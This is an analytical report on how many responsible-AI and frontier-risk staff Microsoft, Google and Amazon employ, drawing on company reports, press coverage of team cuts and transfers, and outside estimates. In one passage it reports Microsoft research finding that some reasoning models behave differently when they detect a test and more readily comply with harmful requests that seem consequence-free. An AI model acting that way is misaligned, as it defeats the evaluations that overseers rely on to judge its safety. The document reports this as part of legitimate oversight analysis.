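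Amazon's silence is weak evidence about how many responsible-AI staff it has. A company with very few would have a reason not to publish the number, but so would a company that spreads the work across many teams and has never added them up. Google had also publicly promised a team of a particular size, which journalists asked about a year later, while Amazon made no such promise.

### The three companies' latest figures

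Microsoft's number is the largest, followed by Google's and then Amazon's. However, Microsoft counted people across the whole company, full time or not, while Google's number is a target for researchers in a single unit. The dates are also three years apart. Google's public statements aren't enough to tell whether it had more or fewer people than Microsoft in 2024 under Microsoft's definition. In the statements compared here, none of the three companies published a company-wide number for staff who work on frontier model risk.

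| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest number | Over 400 | 200 | None found |
| Date | May 2024 | May 2021 | None |
| Unit counted | "Responsible AI community" across the company | Researchers in Marian Croak's responsible AI team | None |
| Full-time share | More than half | Not stated | Not stated |
| Promise or count | Count | Promise with no deadline | Neither |
| Most recent wording | 2026 report, with no total | "Many teams across Google" (August 2026) | "Responsible AI Governance team" (November 2025) |

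## Organisational documents: which jobs the totals include

Microsoft's responsible-AI totals include people who write policy, review risky products, build testing tools, do research, attack models and work in sales. Some of the researchers and testers deal with frontier model risk, while many of the others help ordinary products meet the company's rules. Other Microsoft employees handle dangerous capabilities but may not belong to the responsible-AI community. Google and Amazon employ a similar mix of staff.

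### Who belongs to Microsoft's community

Microsoft gave its fullest list of the community's parts in its 2025 report, a year after it last published a total. It introduced some parts with the words "other teams like", so the list may be incomplete, and it gave no headcount for any part.

| Part of the community | What its members do | Frontier-risk work that Microsoft describes |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Responsible AI | Write policy, advise on regulation, review sensitive uses | Policy, and some reviews of AI for science |
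| Vice presidents and division leads | Make sure a division follows the policy | General oversight only |
| Champions | Help colleagues apply the policy to a product | None |
| Responsible-AI engineering | Build tools for testing and record-keeping | Probably tests of biology and cyber skills |
| Aether, an advisory body | Do research and give advice | None |
| Microsoft Research | Study how models fail and how to test them | Some studies of hidden behaviour |
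| AI Red Team | Attack models and products before release | Some, mixed with other tests |

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, runs the programme. Its staff might draft a new rule, consult researchers, engineers and lawyers about it, and then explain it to product teams while engineers build the tools for following it.

The office's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team advises on individual cases. Microsoft says the team's members have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law, but does not list biology or chemistry. The team can also consult a panel with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The team therefore seems better equipped to judge a hiring tool than whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen.

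Some of the team's cases come close to frontier risk. In 2024 it received more cases than before about AI for scientific research, and reviewers usually work out in detail how someone could misuse the results of such research. Microsoft gave the example of MatterGen, a model that designs new materials, but didn't say how many such cases there were.

Microsoft's use of "frontier" can be misleading. In 2025 the office launched a programme to examine "frontier AI capabilities", but the examples are assistants that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. Neither is one of the five dangerous capabilities in Microsoft's frontier framework, although more capable agents could make loss of control more likely.

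Each division has a vice president who is accountable for its responsible-AI work and sits on a company-wide council that meets quarterly. A division lead and a lead Champion run the work day to day. In a headcount that includes the vice presidents, an executive who also runs a business group counts the same as a full-time responsible-AI tester.

Senior leaders choose the Champions from their own staff. Microsoft describes one example of their work in its account of Copilot for Security, a tool that helps security analysts investigate attacks. A Champion helped the product team recognise that the tool might need a sensitive-use review, so the team reported it early in development. The Champion and the reviewers then helped the team identify risks, such as analysts coming across offensive content in the material they were investigating. This work is useful, but it doesn't require knowledge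 of biological weapons or loss of control.

The community also includes people who build custom AI systems for Microsoft's customers. Microsoft says they submitted about 30 per cent of the sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026. Some members therefore have projects that need review themselves, so the total is not a count of reviewers or safety testers.

Responsible-AI engineers build the tools that other staff use to test products and record the results. In one tool, a language model plays a hostile user in conversations with the product. Another model labels the product's answers, following instructions from human experts, and the software calculates what share was harmful. In 2024 Microsoft extended this testing to election information, song lyrics, and images of violence and self-harm. More recently, it has put more emphasis on offensive cyber skills and added public tests of what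 a model can do in biology research, both relevant to frontier risk. But it added the biology tests along with tests on AI companions and the fair representation of people. An engineer who maintains the testing platform may serve all these purposes in the same week.

Many of the community's researchers come from Aether, which Microsoft set up in 2017, and from Microsoft Research. One Microsoft Research group of researchers, applied scientists and linguists studies whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to. Other researchers found that some reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, and are more likely to comply with a harmful request if it seems to have no real consequences. This matters for frontier risk because a dangerous-capability test is less useful if the model behaves differently after release.

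Microsoft Research also studies many subjects that have little to do with responsible AI, so a total of about 400 probably included only some of its researchers. It isn't clear which ones. Its AI Frontiers lab, for example, works on making AI systems more capable and efficient as well as safer. Microsoft doesn't say whether a researcher there who works only on making models more capable counts as a member of the community.

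The AI Red Team is the part most likely to do frontier-risk work, and it is independent of the product teams. In 2024 it tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI service, but also every new model in the Phi family, which Microsoft designs to be small and cheap to run. The Phi-3 tests covered hate speech, sexual content, violence, phishing and the ability to read the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. In tests of Phi-4, the model guessed at personal traits, such as a speaker's country of origin, in 27 per cent of prompts. These are real product problems, but they are very different from helping someone make a nerve agent. The number of operations the team carries out therefore doesn't show how much frontier-risk testing it does.

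Other staff with relevant duties may be outside the community. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the most frequent subjects. Yet the 2025 list of the community's parts doesn't include the center or the security staff who encrypt model weights and control access to them. Besides counting people who don't work on frontier risk, a responsible-AI total can therefore omit some who do.

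### What the reviews show about people's time

Microsoft's review figures give a rough idea of how these people spend their time. Before releasing a generative AI product or feature, a team has to identify the risks, test for them and add safeguards. Experts then look at the results and can require further work. From July 2025 to June 2026, nearly 2,500 cases entered this process, and Microsoft says 30 per cent were related to AI agents.

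Employees also have to report a project for sensitive-use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect people's life opportunities, injure them or restrict their rights. Microsoft's examples are a system that decides who gets healthcare first, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in a public square that could restrict people's right to assemble. These criteria mainly concern how people will use a system. A chatbot's ability to explain how to make a pathogen might meet the injury criterion, but Microsoft assesses that ability in its most advanced models under its frontier framework.

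Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices, is an example of what a review can involve. The product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI and identified two main risks. The service might rely on poor sources, or it might answer without asking for important details. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. Over 250 clinicians from more than two dozen countries helped evaluate the product. Microsoft doesn't say that any of them belonged to the responsible AI community, and most of them probably didn't, so a single case can involve far more people than those who review it.

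About 135 of the year's 450 or so sensitive-use cases were custom systems for customers, including about 28 in healthcare and life sciences and 13 in financial services. More than 30 per cent of all the cases involved agents or other forms of autonomy. These shares suggest that much of the reviewers' work is about particular customers and products. Microsoft doesn't say what share of the cases involved frontier risks such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

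The yearly number of sensitive-use cases at Microsoft rose fairly steadily, by about half, from 300 in 2023 to 450 in the 12 months to June 2026. The total since 2019 was over 900 when Microsoft reported the 2023 figure, and over 1,900 by June 2026. If the 900 describes the end of 2023, about 1,000 cases arrived over the next two and a half years. Subtracting the 450 from the last 12 months leaves about 550 for the 18 months before that, or roughly 370 a year.

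The number of reviewers is harder to work out, because it depends on the time each case takes:

reviewers (FTE) = cases × hours per case ÷ hours a full-time reviewer works in a year

The number of reviewers Microsoft needs depends heavily on how long each case takes. If a full-time reviewer has 1,600 hours a year for cases, Microsoft needs about four reviewers when a sensitive-use case takes 10 hours and an ordinary generative AI case takes one. It needs about 59 when they take 100 hours and 20 hours. Both assumptions are plausible, since some products need only a short check while others need months of advice. The team behind Copilot for Security dealt with responsible-AI issues every week while Microsoft released the product in stages.

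Even an exact number of hours would give a number of full-time posts, not a headcount. Adding the two kinds of review may also count some products twice, because a generative AI product can need both. Much of the work also happens before a case reaches the experts. In 2024, Microsoft set up a wider network of employees, including Champions, to help product teams prepare for their reviews.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

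Microsoft's frontier framework gives a better idea of the jobs that frontier-risk work requires. Microsoft published it in February 2025 and updated it a year later, adding loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks. The update also aligned its scope with new laws in the European Union, California and New York.

Microsoft runs its initial tests on every model that those laws treat as a frontier model. It also tests any model, including another company's, that it has trained further using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It runs these tests during the main stage of training, after that stage, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release, then repeats them at least every six months. A model that stays in use for a year after release therefore goes through at least six rounds, but one engineer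 could probably run many of them because they consist of standard benchmarks.

The deeper assessment needs more kinds of specialist. Some work out how a particular attacker would proceed and where they would get stuck, and Microsoft takes advice from outside experts on this. Machine-learning engineers then try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by setting up several copies to work together, and other staff judge the answers. If Microsoft rates a model as high risk, security testers also try to steal its weights as a real attacker would.

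Microsoft doesn't say in the framework which unit does this work or how many people it has. The AI Red Team probably does some of it, since Microsoft uses that team for its highest-risk models.

The framework is clearer about who makes the decisions. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, then decide whether to release the model. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include arguments that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model safely. Natasha Crampton, as chief responsible AI officer, reviews any change to these practices before Microsoft adopts it. These jobs are important, but they probably take up only a small part of a few people's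 time. Adding more executives would increase the headcount without improving the tests.

Microsoft gets much of its scientific expertise from outside the company. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that do general AI testing, as well as the eight firms and government institutes that supply expertise on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let government evaluators with national-security expertise examine its models.

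How much work these outsiders do can vary a lot. Microsoft sometimes gives them access to a model so they can test it themselves, and sometimes only asks them to review tests its own staff have run. A firm that spends two months attacking a model and one that spends two days reading a report would both count as outside evaluators.

A small number of frontier specialists on Microsoft's payroll is hard to interpret, because a company could reasonably hire few biologists if government scientists know more about weapons and can test its models. But an outside institute has other models to test and may not be available just before a release. The company also still needs people who can choose the right evaluators, understand what they find and fix the problems. Readers can't tell from the number of outside partners whether Microsoft has enough of its own staff for this work.

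### Google's and Amazon's units

Google and Amazon also have frontier frameworks, which again cover decisions in more detail than staff. The February 2025 version of Google's framework calls for a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning threshold, and bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. The framework doesn't give the number of people who run the tests that lead to the warning.

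Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, is more specific about who receives the results. The team that runs the tests reports any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and Amazon's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and review the safety results before deciding whether to launch. Amazon also made the framework part of its company-wide responsible-AI governance programme, so some of its governance staff probably work on frontier risks as well as fairness and privacy. Amazon gives no headcount for either kind of work.

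The other units that Google and Amazon describe are as mixed as Microsoft's. Google's AI Red Team and Novel AI Testing team, and Amazon's red-team network, could all do some frontier-risk testing alongside other work, so a total that included them would still need a breakdown.

### What job advertisements can add

Job advertisements are weak evidence of who already works at a company, although they can show that it wants a certain kind of specialist and often describe the duties in more detail than an annual report does. The person hired may replace someone who has left, one advertisement may cover several posts, and a company may cancel a post without filling it. Advertisements also leave out people who move to responsible-AI work from another job in the company, which is how Microsoft finds its Champions.

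Counts of open advertisements also overrepresent hard-to-fill jobs. The average number of open advertisements for a job equals the number of hires a year multiplied by the fraction of a year that each post stays open. If a company hires ten product reviewers a year and takes one month to fill each post, it has about 0.8 open posts for reviewers on an average day. If it also hires five biosecurity testers a year and takes six months to fill each post, it has 2.5 open posts for testers. There would be about three times as many advertisements for biosecurity testers as for reviewers, although the company hires twice as many reviewers.

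### The case for spreading the work, and for counting it separately

In its 2024 report, Microsoft developed Crampton's argument against relying on a single team, writing that "no one team or organization can be solely responsible" for getting the company to adopt responsible-AI practices. Everyone who builds a product has to follow the rules, so people close to the product have to understand them. Researchers know about new risks, policy staff turn this knowledge into requirements, and engineers can tell them whether a requirement is technically possible.

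The reviews support this argument. A central office would struggle to know enough about 2,500 products and features a year, and it would often hear about problems late. The Champion who helped the Copilot for Security team could raise the issue while the product was early in development. Spreading the work also makes it harder for product teams to treat safety as another team's responsibility.

But this argument for involving many people doesn't show that a company should report them all as one number. Suppose two companies each have 400 people in their responsible AI communities, but one has 40 specialists who test for dangerous capabilities and the other has two. Both would publish the same total. A broad total is especially unhelpful if the specialists are spread thinly, because a serious test for weapons capabilities needs biologists, machine-learning engineers and security staff to work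 on the same model at the same time.

Whether it's better to spread specialists across product teams or keep them together depends on where a risk comes from. Bad health advice depends heavily on the product and its users, so it helps to have a specialist on the product team. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon depends largely on the model itself, and a small expert team can test for it before hundreds of products use that model. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its frontier framework, where it leaves risks that depend on use and local norms to its broader programme. It also keeps some of the work central, in an AI Red Team that is independent of the product teams.

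The share of frontier specialists also depends on how many products a company has. A company with hundreds of products may need hundreds of Champions, but the number of frontier testers it needs depends more on how many advanced models it trains and how dangerous they might be. Ten good testers could be enough for one model but far too few for five due for release in the same month. Microsoft could report how many people work in each part of its broad community, which would let readers judge the two kinds of work separately.

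## Press and insider reports: the sizes of named teams

Companies rarely publish the size of a single responsible-AI team. The size usually becomes public when a company closes, cuts or moves the team, because employees then talk to journalists. Such press reports give sizes for one team at Microsoft and several at Google, ranging from about seven people to about 250. Only one of these teams, a group of roughly 90 at Google DeepMind, had weapons risks among its main subjects.

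| Team | Reported size | Main task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Ethics & Society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 in October 2022 | Applying AI principles to product design | Microsoft closed it in March 2023 |
| Google: Ethical AI | About 10 in 2021 | Research on harms from AI | It lost both its leaders |
| Google: Responsible Innovation | About 30 in January 2024 | Reviewing projects against Google's AI principles | Google split it |
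| Google: trust and safety solutions | About 250 in March 2024 | Trust and safety, including problems with Gemini | Google cut fewer than 10 jobs |
| Google DeepMind: AI Responsibility | About 90 in August 2026 | Testing for weapons risks and studying chatbots' effects on users | Google planned to move it to global affairs |

### Microsoft's Ethics & Society team

Ethics & Society helped Microsoft's product teams turn the company's AI principles into designs. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023), published in the technology newsletter Platformer, broke the news that Microsoft had laid off the whole team as part of cuts that affected 10,000 employees. *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the closure to 6 March and places the team in a group that researched and built AI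 services.

According to Platformer, the team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and other staff. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to roughly seven, so most of the decline came before the layoff that made the news. It isn't clear how many people left the team in October, because some of the 30 may have left earlier.

Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the reorganisation to the team. He said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

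Microsoft gave a similar account of the moves in May 2023 but explained them differently. It wrote that it had moved former Ethics & Society members into user research and design teams to give those teams specialist expertise, and had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service. It then closed what was left of Ethics & Society, which affected seven people. Microsoft's number matches Platformer's, so the size of the final cut is about as well established as any such figure.

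Current and former employees told Schiffer and Newton that the closure left Microsoft without a dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in responsibility work was growing. Neowin's *Microsoft lays off its team responsible for ensuring responsible AI* quotes a company statement that it was investing in "people, processes" and partnerships. Seven weeks after Platformer's report, Microsoft published the total of nearly 350 people.

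Both sides could be right. An ethics specialist who joins a design team may keep doing the same work, closer to the product, but they also have a new manager and a product to finish. Microsoft hasn't published how much time the former members still spent on ethics.

A company can also break up a specialist team of 30 this way and lose very few people from its responsible-AI headcount. Suppose 23 people worked on ethics full time and then took design jobs in which ethics was still a core part of their work. Microsoft would include all 23 in its responsible-AI headcount before and after the move. If the company had 129 full-timers left afterwards, as it did in May 2023, its full-time group would have shrunk by 15 per cent without any change in the headcount. The seven people it laid off equal 2 per cent of that year's total.

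The closure is weak evidence about frontier model risk. Ethics & Society had been identifying risks from adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's products, and some of those risks may have been severe. But its main job was product design, and a team of designers and philosophers would have needed other experts to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

### Google's reviewers and trust and safety staff

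The Ethical AI team that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led had about 10 members in 2021. It was one of several teams in an organisation of about 100 people, which Google promised to expand to 200 researchers. Because the two groups have similar names, a reader could compare the 10 with the promised 200 and wrongly conclude that Google planned to make its ethics staff 20 times larger.

Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed the company's own projects for compliance with its AI principles. Google set up the team in 2018 after protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. Most product teams didn't have to request a review, so this number doesn't show what share of Google's AI projects the team reviewed.

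WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (January 2024), citing four anonymous sources, that Google was restructuring the team, which had roughly 30 members. About 90 per cent of them (about 27 people) would move to trust and safety, and the other 10 per cent (about three) would stay. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, had left that role, and Sara Tangdall, one of its most influential members, left that month for Salesforce.

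BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* noted that there were no reports of layoffs in this reorganisation. A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the change would strengthen and expand responsible innovation across the company by bringing it into an established trust and safety programme. He declined to explain how Google would handle the reviews in future. How it handles them matters more than the change of department, since 27 people contribute much more to a responsible-AI programme if they still review new AI products than if they now remove spam.

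The team's size and number of reviews also give a rough upper limit on the average time per review. If each of the 30 people worked 1,600 hours a year, the team had 48,000 hours, or at most 96 for each of 500 reviews. The real average was probably lower, because the team must have had other duties. At 96 hours each, the roughly 450 sensitive-use cases that Microsoft received in the year to June 2026 would take about 27 full-time reviewers. Microsoft's cases may be harder or easier than Google's, but the comparison suggests that a few dozen people could handle them.

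Responsible Innovation was a small part of Google's workforce in this area. BTW Media also mentioned other teams and hundreds of additional staff who worked on AI oversight. "Hundreds" is the closest these reports come to a company-wide number. It could mean 200 people or 900, so we can't tell from it whether Google had more responsible-AI staff at the time than Microsoft, which had just over 400.

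Two months later, Google cut jobs in a much larger group. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reported in March 2024 that Google was laying off fewer than 10 people from a trust and safety team of about 250, or less than 4 per cent. Bloomberg Law wrote that spring that layoffs had "gutted" trust and safety teams at Meta and Google. This cut was far too small to fit that description, though Google may have made larger ones elsewhere.

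The same report shows how much trust and safety can overlap with responsible AI. Google had asked members of the team to be available over the weekend to deal with problematic output from Gemini. An analyst who did this was doing responsible-AI work, whatever their department. But problematic output usually means offensive or inaccurate answers, so this isn't evidence that any of the 250 worked on frontier model risk.

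Google reorganised its responsible-AI staff again in April 2024. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the responsible-AI teams in Google's research organisation would move to Google DeepMind. The company had recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was putting more money into testing AI. Pichai gave no team sizes. The group that Google had promised to double had been in the research organisation, so some of its researchers probably moved to DeepMind.

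### The 90 people leaving Google DeepMind

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google planned to move DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, roughly 90 people, to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. Drecksler (2026) noted in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* that the Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change. DIGITIMES dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation.

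*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to DeepMind's teams on 5 August. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, was stepping down as chief executive to become its chairman, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. Five days later, Fortune published an article about the lab's problems, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

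The AI Responsibility team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is clearly frontier-risk work. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. The psychological research is harder to classify, because a study of whether lonely users become dependent on a chatbot concerns an ordinary consumer product, while a study of whether a model can change the beliefs of millions of people comes closer to frontier model risk.

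None of the accounts gives a breakdown of the 90 people by these subjects. Some of the 90 may be managers, policy specialists or engineers who support both kinds of work. The team therefore has at most 90 weapons testers, though Google may have others elsewhere.

Google may have more frontier-risk staff than this figure, because other parts of DeepMind work on the same risks. Safety teams that deal with model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in the lab, according to Daily News, though its summary is anonymous and a weak source. Stanford's profile *Tom Lue* describes the DeepMind vice president as overseeing "frontier AI safety & governance teams" along with legal and public policy staff. DeepMind also has an AGI safety and alignment team, which researches how to keep very capable AI systems under human control. The coverage of the transfer doesn't give sizes for these groups.

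Members of the AI Responsibility team told their managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Blueprint for Free Speech reports that the company refused. Another concern was that the team would find it harder to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

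A tester who works alongside the people training a model might hear early that they are teaching it to use protein-design software, and could start preparing suitable tests. If the tester works in another division, they may not hear about this until the model is almost finished, which leaves them less time to run the tests and the developers less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

The effect on independence is less obvious. Global affairs represents Google to governments, some of which may want to regulate its models, so its managers have a reason to prefer reassuring results. DeepMind's managers do too, because they want to release their models. Moving the testers out of the lab could make them more independent of the developers but less independent of the lobbyists. Which matters more depends largely on who can delay a release.

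Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, tried to reassure her staff that their work would not change and that they would keep the same number of people and their access to DeepMind and its computing infrastructure. Darth Sahara's article for the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), also reports her saying that the company would continue to support the publication of research. These reported assurances don't cover the power to delay a release. Google said that combining its responsibility teams would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products.

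King had already led responsibility at DeepMind for some time. In February she signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) as DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. Keeping the same leader should help the team keep its contacts in the lab, at least at first. Outsiders could check the promise about staff numbers if Google published the team's size again in a year, but they would find it much harder to check whether testers still heard about new models early enough.

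Google's history partly supports the critics. In 2024 it moved responsible-AI teams into DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Two years later it was moving a responsibility team the other way, and both times it argued that the change would strengthen the work. If being close to the developers helped in 2024, Google needs to explain why the AI Responsibility team can now do without it, or how King's promise of access will make up for the distance.

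Google had made a similar move with Responsible Innovation in 2022, when it put the team into the compliance unit of global affairs. The company described this as a way to get "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its users, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team still carried out more than 500 reviews the following year, though that number doesn't show how critical the reviews were. Google split the team soon afterwards.

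The August reports describe a plan, and no later report confirming the move has turned up. Google may have moved the team on schedule, delayed the move or changed who it covered. It is safest to say that DeepMind had an AI Responsibility team of roughly 90 people in late August 2026, and that Google intended to move it within weeks.

### How these reports can mislead

Journalists report cuts more often than hiring. People who lose their jobs may be angry enough to call a reporter, but nobody has much reason to call one when a team hires two more testers. Suppose a company has ten responsible-AI teams of 20 people each. If over a year it cuts two of the teams by half and adds four people to each of the other eight, its responsible-AI staff grows from 200 to 212, but somebody who follows the news may hear only that it has cut 20 jobs.

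The bias can also work in the company's favour. If two people resign from each of the ten teams and the company doesn't replace them, it has also lost 20 people, but the press may not report it. A lack of bad news is therefore poor evidence that a company has kept its staff.

Journalists also tend to compare a team's last size with its largest. Microsoft's Ethics & Society team had about 30 people at its peak and seven at the end, a fall of more than three-quarters. But starting from the peak makes any team whose size varies look as if it has shrunk. The company's total responsible-AI headcount may have grown over the same period, as Microsoft said it had.

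Many of the sources are anonymous, and at Google they have good reason to be. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that staff at DeepMind's London offices are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say in public. Such limits make it risky for employees to correct a wrong number under their own names, even when the correction would make the company look better. The people who speak anyway are probably more critical than their colleagues.

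This is a bigger problem for opinions than for team sizes. A member of a team of 30 knows roughly how many colleagues they have and gains little by lying about it, but someone who dislikes a move is more likely to predict that it will reduce the team's independence. Still, a team size can depend on a single source. In the report on Google's trust and safety cuts, only one of the anonymous sources gave the figure of fewer than 10 people.

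The evidence is stronger where reporters had documents or recordings. Platformer had audio of Montgomery's meeting, and the Journal had seen the email about the transfer. Microsoft later confirmed how many people it had laid off from Ethics & Society. The claim that Responsible Innovation had about 30 members is less well supported, although Google didn't dispute it in its reported reply.

Articles that repeat one reporter's figure count as a single piece of evidence, and they also repeat any mistake the reporter made. Several outlets gave the size of DeepMind's team as 90, but most of them were directly or indirectly repeating the Journal. Neowin and DeepLearning.AI similarly relied on Platformer for the Ethics & Society story, and BTW Media repeated WIRED's findings.

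Moves between departments cause a different kind of error. The transfer of the AI Responsibility team would lower DeepMind's count by about 90 and leave Google's total unchanged. If a newspaper truthfully reported that DeepMind had lost the team, a reader could easily conclude that Google had 90 fewer people working on AI safety. Google's total would fall only if those people left the company or stopped doing the work.

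Moves can still lead to real losses later, because some of the people who asked to stay in DeepMind but couldn't may resign. If nine of the 90 left and Google didn't replace them, the team would be 10 per cent smaller. Those departures would probably get less attention than the transfer, since they would happen one at a time.

Because of the moves, adding the reported sizes together could also count some people twice. The responsible-AI research group of about 100 in 2021, the 30 people in Responsible Innovation, the 250 in trust and safety and the 90 at DeepMind come to 470. But up to 27 members of Responsible Innovation may be among the 250, because they moved to trust and safety two months before the report on that team. Up to 90 of the researchers from 2021 could be in the DeepMind team. These could therefore be as few as 353 different people, some of whom will have left Google since.

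Teams that a company doesn't cut or reorganize may never appear in the news. None of these reports gives the size of Microsoft's AI Red Team or DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, though both matter more for frontier risk than Ethics & Society did. The reports also don't give the number of safety staff at Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models, or the size of the responsible-AI group that works on Amazon's models.

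Outsiders can't tell from company-wide layoff figures what happened to a responsible-AI team. The seven people from Ethics & Society were less than 0.1% of the 10,000 employees affected by Microsoft's cuts in 2023, so nobody could have worked out from the total that a whole ethics team had gone. The layoffs of 2025 and 2026 raise the same difficulty. To measure their effect on a responsible-AI team, an outsider would need to know its size before and after, and how many members had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company.

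## Outside counts and estimates of the share working on frontier model risk

No outside count of the responsible-AI staff who work on frontier model risk has turned up for Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The best-known estimate, that at most 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsible AI, covers responsible AI as a whole and combines numbers from different dates. For Amazon, the names on published evaluations give a minimum of eight people in January 2026. For Microsoft and Google, the available numbers give only bounds on the size of particular groups.

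### The Center for AI Policy's 4 per cent

The Center for AI Policy published its estimate on 3 May 2024, two days after Microsoft reported that it had over 400 people working on responsible AI. The Center divided the 300 FTE that it assumed they supplied by 7,133, the number of AI employees that the data company glass.ai had attributed to Microsoft in March 2023:

300 ÷ 7,133 = 4.2%

Glass.ai's number was more than a year old, and the Center presumed that Microsoft's AI workforce had grown since then. A larger workforce would make the share smaller, so the Center wrote "at most" 4 per cent.

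But the 300 was an assumption, and the actual figure could have been higher. If part-timers gave between a tenth and three-quarters of their time, the community supplied between about 224 and 357 FTE. Microsoft's staff numbers for May 2023, only two months after glass.ai's count, give a lower range of about 151 to 295 FTE on the same assumptions, or 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of the 7,133.

The size of the AI workforce is uncertain too. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, a database of companies' AI research, patents and hiring, lists 5,598 AI workers at Microsoft. ETO last updated the site in December 2024, but its number is 22 per cent lower than glass.ai's. The two sources probably define an AI worker differently, since Microsoft is unlikely to have lost a fifth of its AI staff during an AI boom.

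| Responsible-AI working time | Share of 7,133 (glass.ai) | Share of 5,598 (ETO) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 FTE | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 300 FTE | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 357 FTE | 5.0% | 6.4% |

The Center's estimate is therefore about right, but "at most" is too strong. The two counts may also cover different people, which better numbers wouldn't fix. Microsoft's community includes people in policy and sales, whom a data company may not class as AI employees. If 100 of the 300 FTE came from such people, only 200 of the 7,133 would work on responsible AI, or 2.8 per cent.

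Even if the 4 per cent figure were correct, it would be the share of AI staff who work on responsible AI as a whole. The Center argued that much of this work had little to do with safety and gave two examples. The first was that the responsible AI team had been "accelerating scientific discovery in natural sciences". The Center misread Microsoft's report, which uses the phrase to describe one goal of a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models. The programme had 212 lead researchers at 117 institutions, and another of its goals was research on aligning AI with human values. Some Microsoft staff must run the programme, but the scientists who use it to generate hypotheses aren't part of Microsoft's responsible-AI community.

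The Center's other example is stronger. Microsoft's researchers had built a prototype Excel add-in that helps people check AI-generated code and studied when code suggestions help programmers most. The Center thought this sounded more like market research than safety research. Microsoft presented the add-in as a way to stop people from relying too heavily on AI output, which fits the company's definition of responsible AI, but neither project is frontier-risk work. The Center also wrote that "a large portion of the team" did basic quality control. Microsoft's report has no staff breakdown that could support this.

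The Center also searched the report for eight words, including "catastrophe", "weapon", "virus" and "nuclear", and found none of them. It found "hack" only in a reference to a hackathon. The search was accurate for the body of the report, but it missed the terms Microsoft used instead. Microsoft devoted a page to "frontier models" and acknowledged that they present risks of harm. It also planned outside tests of "biosecurity" and "cybersecurity" capabilities, and described stricter security for its most capable models.

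Still, these passages cover plans, partnerships and safeguards, not how many people work on them. The Center asked Microsoft to publish more about who works on extreme risks and what they do. That request was reasonable despite the mistakes in the article.

### Staff profiles and job titles

ETO gets its worker data from Revelio Labs, which compiles information on companies' workforces, and from other providers. An advantage of its data is that the method is the same for every company. ETO lists 5,924 AI workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 15,009 at Amazon. But these totals include everyone with an AI job and don't separate safety staff from the people who build the models, so they can be the denominator when calculating the share working on frontier risk, but they don't give the number of frontier specialists.

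An outsider with access to the profiles could search them for job titles such as "AI safety researcher". The result would probably contain large errors in both directions. Suppose a company has 30 people who test models for dangerous capabilities, but only 10 have "safety" in their titles. Another 40 employees have "safety" in their titles because they moderate content. The search would find 50 people, 40 of them content moderators, and would miss 20 of the 30 testers.

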